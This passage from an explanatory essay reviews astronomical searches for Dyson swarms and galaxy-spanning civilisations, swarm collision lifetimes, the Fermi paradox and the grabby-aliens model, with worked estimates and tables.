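*The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) describes how to check such galaxies by comparing their infrared and radio emission. Massive young stars heat dust, and when they explode they produce fast particles that give off radio waves, so natural infrared and radio emission usually rise together. A civilisation's waste heat would add infrared without the radio waves. The survey's reddest galaxies mostly had the radio emission expected from natural causes, which suggests that galaxy-spanning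 civilisations are very rare or absent.

A threshold of 50 or 85 per cent would miss a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, lowered the threshold by modelling the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy together. They used brightness measurements at 24 wavelengths for 129 galaxies, and tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data. It could detect swarms that caught 4 to 5 per cent of the light in old, quiet galaxies, but in galaxies still forming stars a swarm had to catch about 20 per cent to be detected. The light from all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms catching a quarter of their light.

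One galaxy in the sample, M77, shows how easily dust can be mistaken for technology. When the model allowed for a swarm, it assigned the swarm 18 per cent of the starlight, although astronomers already knew that a black hole at the galaxy's centre was heating dust. Excluding the centre cut the figure to 10 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) report a much tighter limit in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. From 19,617 galaxies, they calculate that at most 0.016 per cent could be turning 21 per cent or more of a typical galaxy's starlight into heat at 300 K. Curtis and colleagues object that this method can't identify waste heat, because it treats all the infrared from a galaxy as an upper limit on that heat.

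The limit of 0.016 per cent comes from dividing 3 by the number of galaxies too faint in the infrared to contain that much waste heat, which must be about 18,600. The calculation leaves out the other thousand or so galaxies, which would include any that had so much waste heat. The safe conclusion is that about 95 per cent of the sample has no such civilisation. The rest could have one, though dust is a much more likely explanation for their infrared brightness.

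All these searches would miss a civilisation that ran its computers very cold to get more computing from each joule. *Slysh haloes* (2026) points out that its waste heat would be at submillimetre wavelengths, far beyond the range of WISE. A civilisation short of building material would run warmer, because cold radiators have to be enormous. The limit for extremely cold galaxies is stricter. Brian Lacki showed in 2016 that a catalogue of microwave sources covering about three million galaxies contains none that is completely enclosed and only slightly warmer than empty space. That search would miss a civilisation that enclosed only some of a galaxy's stars.

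### How long a swarm stays visible

A swarm might not outlive its builders by much. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates what happens when nobody steers the collectors. If their orbits are random, a collector's average time before its first collision is roughly

P/(2πF)

where P is the time it takes to orbit the star and F is the fraction of the starlight that the swarm catches. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months. A swarm that catches a tenth of the light has about 19 months.

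The rest of the destruction is much quicker, because each collision can produce hundreds of fragments fast enough to wreck other collectors. Lacki estimates that the fragments could grind a complete swarm around the Sun to dust in a couple of days. A swarm around a small red dwarf would have to orbit much closer to receive equally strong light. Its collectors would start colliding within about 18 hours, and the destruction could then take ten minutes.

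Putting the collectors on orbits that don't cross would only delay collisions. The gravity of planets and companion stars slowly changes the shape of the orbits and can make them cross within millions of years. Sunlight also pushes different collectors by different amounts. Most untended swarms would therefore disappear quickly compared with the life of a star, but a swarm that machines kept repairing could last much longer.

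The limit from Project Hephaistos applies only to swarms that exist now, so it is weaker if swarms are short-lived. If each swarm lasted a million years at some random time in the past 10 billion years, there would have been about 10,000 swarms in total for every one visible today. As many as one star in 150 could then have had a swarm at some point without contradicting the search. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* suggests searching lunar soil for microscopic grains left by past swarms.

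### Fermi's question

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where all the aliens were. Armstrong and Sandberg made the puzzle harder with designs for intergalactic probes. They counted millions of galaxies from which such probes could have reached us by now, so an explanation has to cover those galaxies as well as our own.

The simplest explanation for why we see no other civilisations is that there are hardly any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this should not surprise anyone who properly accounts for uncertainty. Most estimates of the number of civilisations multiply single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life, which hides how far wrong those guesses could be.

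"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the mistake of replacing uncertain factors with their averages. In its example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying their averages of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is only 4 × 10^-44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its full range, a few very small ones often make the product tiny, and the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

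Sandberg and colleagues then randomly recombined the published guesses for the real factors. This gave about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures reflect the range of opinion among researchers, who could all be wrong in the same direction. The greatest uncertainty is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues argue that, given present knowledge, this rate is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude.

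An empty sky is strong evidence against civilisations that are both common and expansive, but fairly weak evidence against expansion, because civilisations may be rare. Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone thinks civilisations are equally likely to be common or rare, and equally likely to expand or stay small, so that each of the four combinations has a 25 per cent chance. If we would certainly see civilisations that were both common and expanding, the empty sky rules out only that combination, and the chance that civilisations expand falls from 50 per cent to 33. For someone who gave civilisations only a 10 per cent chance of being common, it falls to 47 per cent.

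### Grabby aliens

Fast-expanding civilisations may also exist in large numbers but not have reached us yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call them "grabby" in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A grabby civilisation expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation stops it.

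In the model, life had to get through several very unlikely steps before anything like humanity could evolve. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n. Cancer follows the same pattern, because a cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations before it becomes malignant. With six steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as the Earth would be a million times as likely to produce advanced life.

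Humanity looks strangely early, since many small stars will shine for trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets can't support advanced life for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in unoccupied space has to arise before then.

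The model has three parameters, each with its own source of evidence:

| Parameter | How Hanson and colleagues estimate it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps, n | From the timing of events in the Earth's history | about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which grabby civilisations arise | By treating humanity's date as typical of their starting dates | they already control 40 to 50% of the universe |
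| Speed of expansion | From the fact that we see none of them | a large fraction of light speed |

The estimate of n relies on the fact that hard steps tend to be evenly spaced when all of them happen to fit into a limited period, even if some are much harder than others. On Earth, that period lasts about 5.4 billion years, from when the planet first became habitable until it can no longer support complex life. About 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests roughly four steps, but life first appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or more.

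With these parameters, Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants to meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. They also expect quiet civilisations to be rare. Our galaxy could have had even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby.

The model assumes that civilisations expand and uses the silence to work out how fast, so it can't serve as evidence that they expand quickly. It also treats the date of humanity's appearance as typical, which is a large assumption to rest on one example. And if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely suitable for advanced life, we may not be early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would require life to follow a path much like the Earth's, and that it might also arise in places such as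 ocean worlds.

Ivliev challenges the assumption that expansion is visible. Machines that spread between stars but used little energy would not change how a galaxy looks, so seeing no frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues themselves consider that astronomers may have missed the changes because they are subtle. In that case, civilisations could expand more slowly, and the borders of their territories should appear as long arcs across the sky.

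### Why expanders are hard to see

If grabby civilisations already control half the universe, every young civilisation is in the other half. People could not have evolved on a planet that another civilisation had dismantled a billion years earlier, so we can infer little from the Earth being intact about how often civilisations dismantle planets elsewhere.

The same selection effect weakens the evidence from surveys of nearby galaxies. Half the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are within about 280 million light-years, and in the grabby aliens model a single civilisation eventually takes at least 100,000 galaxies. A civilisation expanding from anywhere in that region would probably have reached the other galaxies, including ours, unless it started recently. The thousands of empty galaxies around us may therefore be little more than one piece of evidence that no such civilisation has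 reached this part of the universe. They are better evidence against civilisations that fill one galaxy and stop.

Fast expanders also give very little warning. If a civilisation starts expanding from a distance D at speed v, its first light arrives after a time D/c, where c is the speed of light, and its first probes arrive after D/v. The warning is the difference between the two:

D × (1/v − 1/c)

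The table shows how much warning we would have of a civilisation expanding towards us from a billion light-years away. The last column shows what share of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us would still be on their way, assuming they have arisen at a steady rate throughout space. Neither column accounts for the expansion of the universe.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning | Share visible but not yet here |
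|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 80% | 250 million years | 49% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

If civilisations expanded at 99 per cent of light speed, 97 out of 100 of those close enough to see would have arrived already, and nobody would be here to see them. Hanson and colleagues likewise find that if grabby civilisations expand faster than about three-quarters of light speed, people in our position are more likely to see none than one.

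None of this would hide a civilisation that converts its own planets and stays at home. Its swarm of collectors would be visible for as long as it kept them working, and would not endanger observers elsewhere. The search of five million stars is therefore a fairer test of such civilisations than of expanders.

### Thirty years or three thousand

Even if astronomers confirmed a swarm, they could not tell how long it took to build. Suppose one star in two million has a swarm and a typical swarm lasts a million years. If each takes 30 years to build, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable for Mercury, about one star in 67 billion has a swarm under construction at any moment. If heat extends construction to 3,000 years, the figure is one in 670 million. In either case, a search of five million stars would almost certainly find no swarm under construction.

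Surveys of whole galaxies help even less with this question. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to observe us. A complete swarm around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The astronomer could confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 15 to 30 light-years.

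In a galaxy of 300 billion stars, the same assumptions give four or five swarms under construction if building takes 30 years, and about 450 if it takes 3,000. To measure construction speed directly, astronomers would have to watch a large part of the galaxy for decades, looking for stars that fade in visible light while brightening in the infrared.
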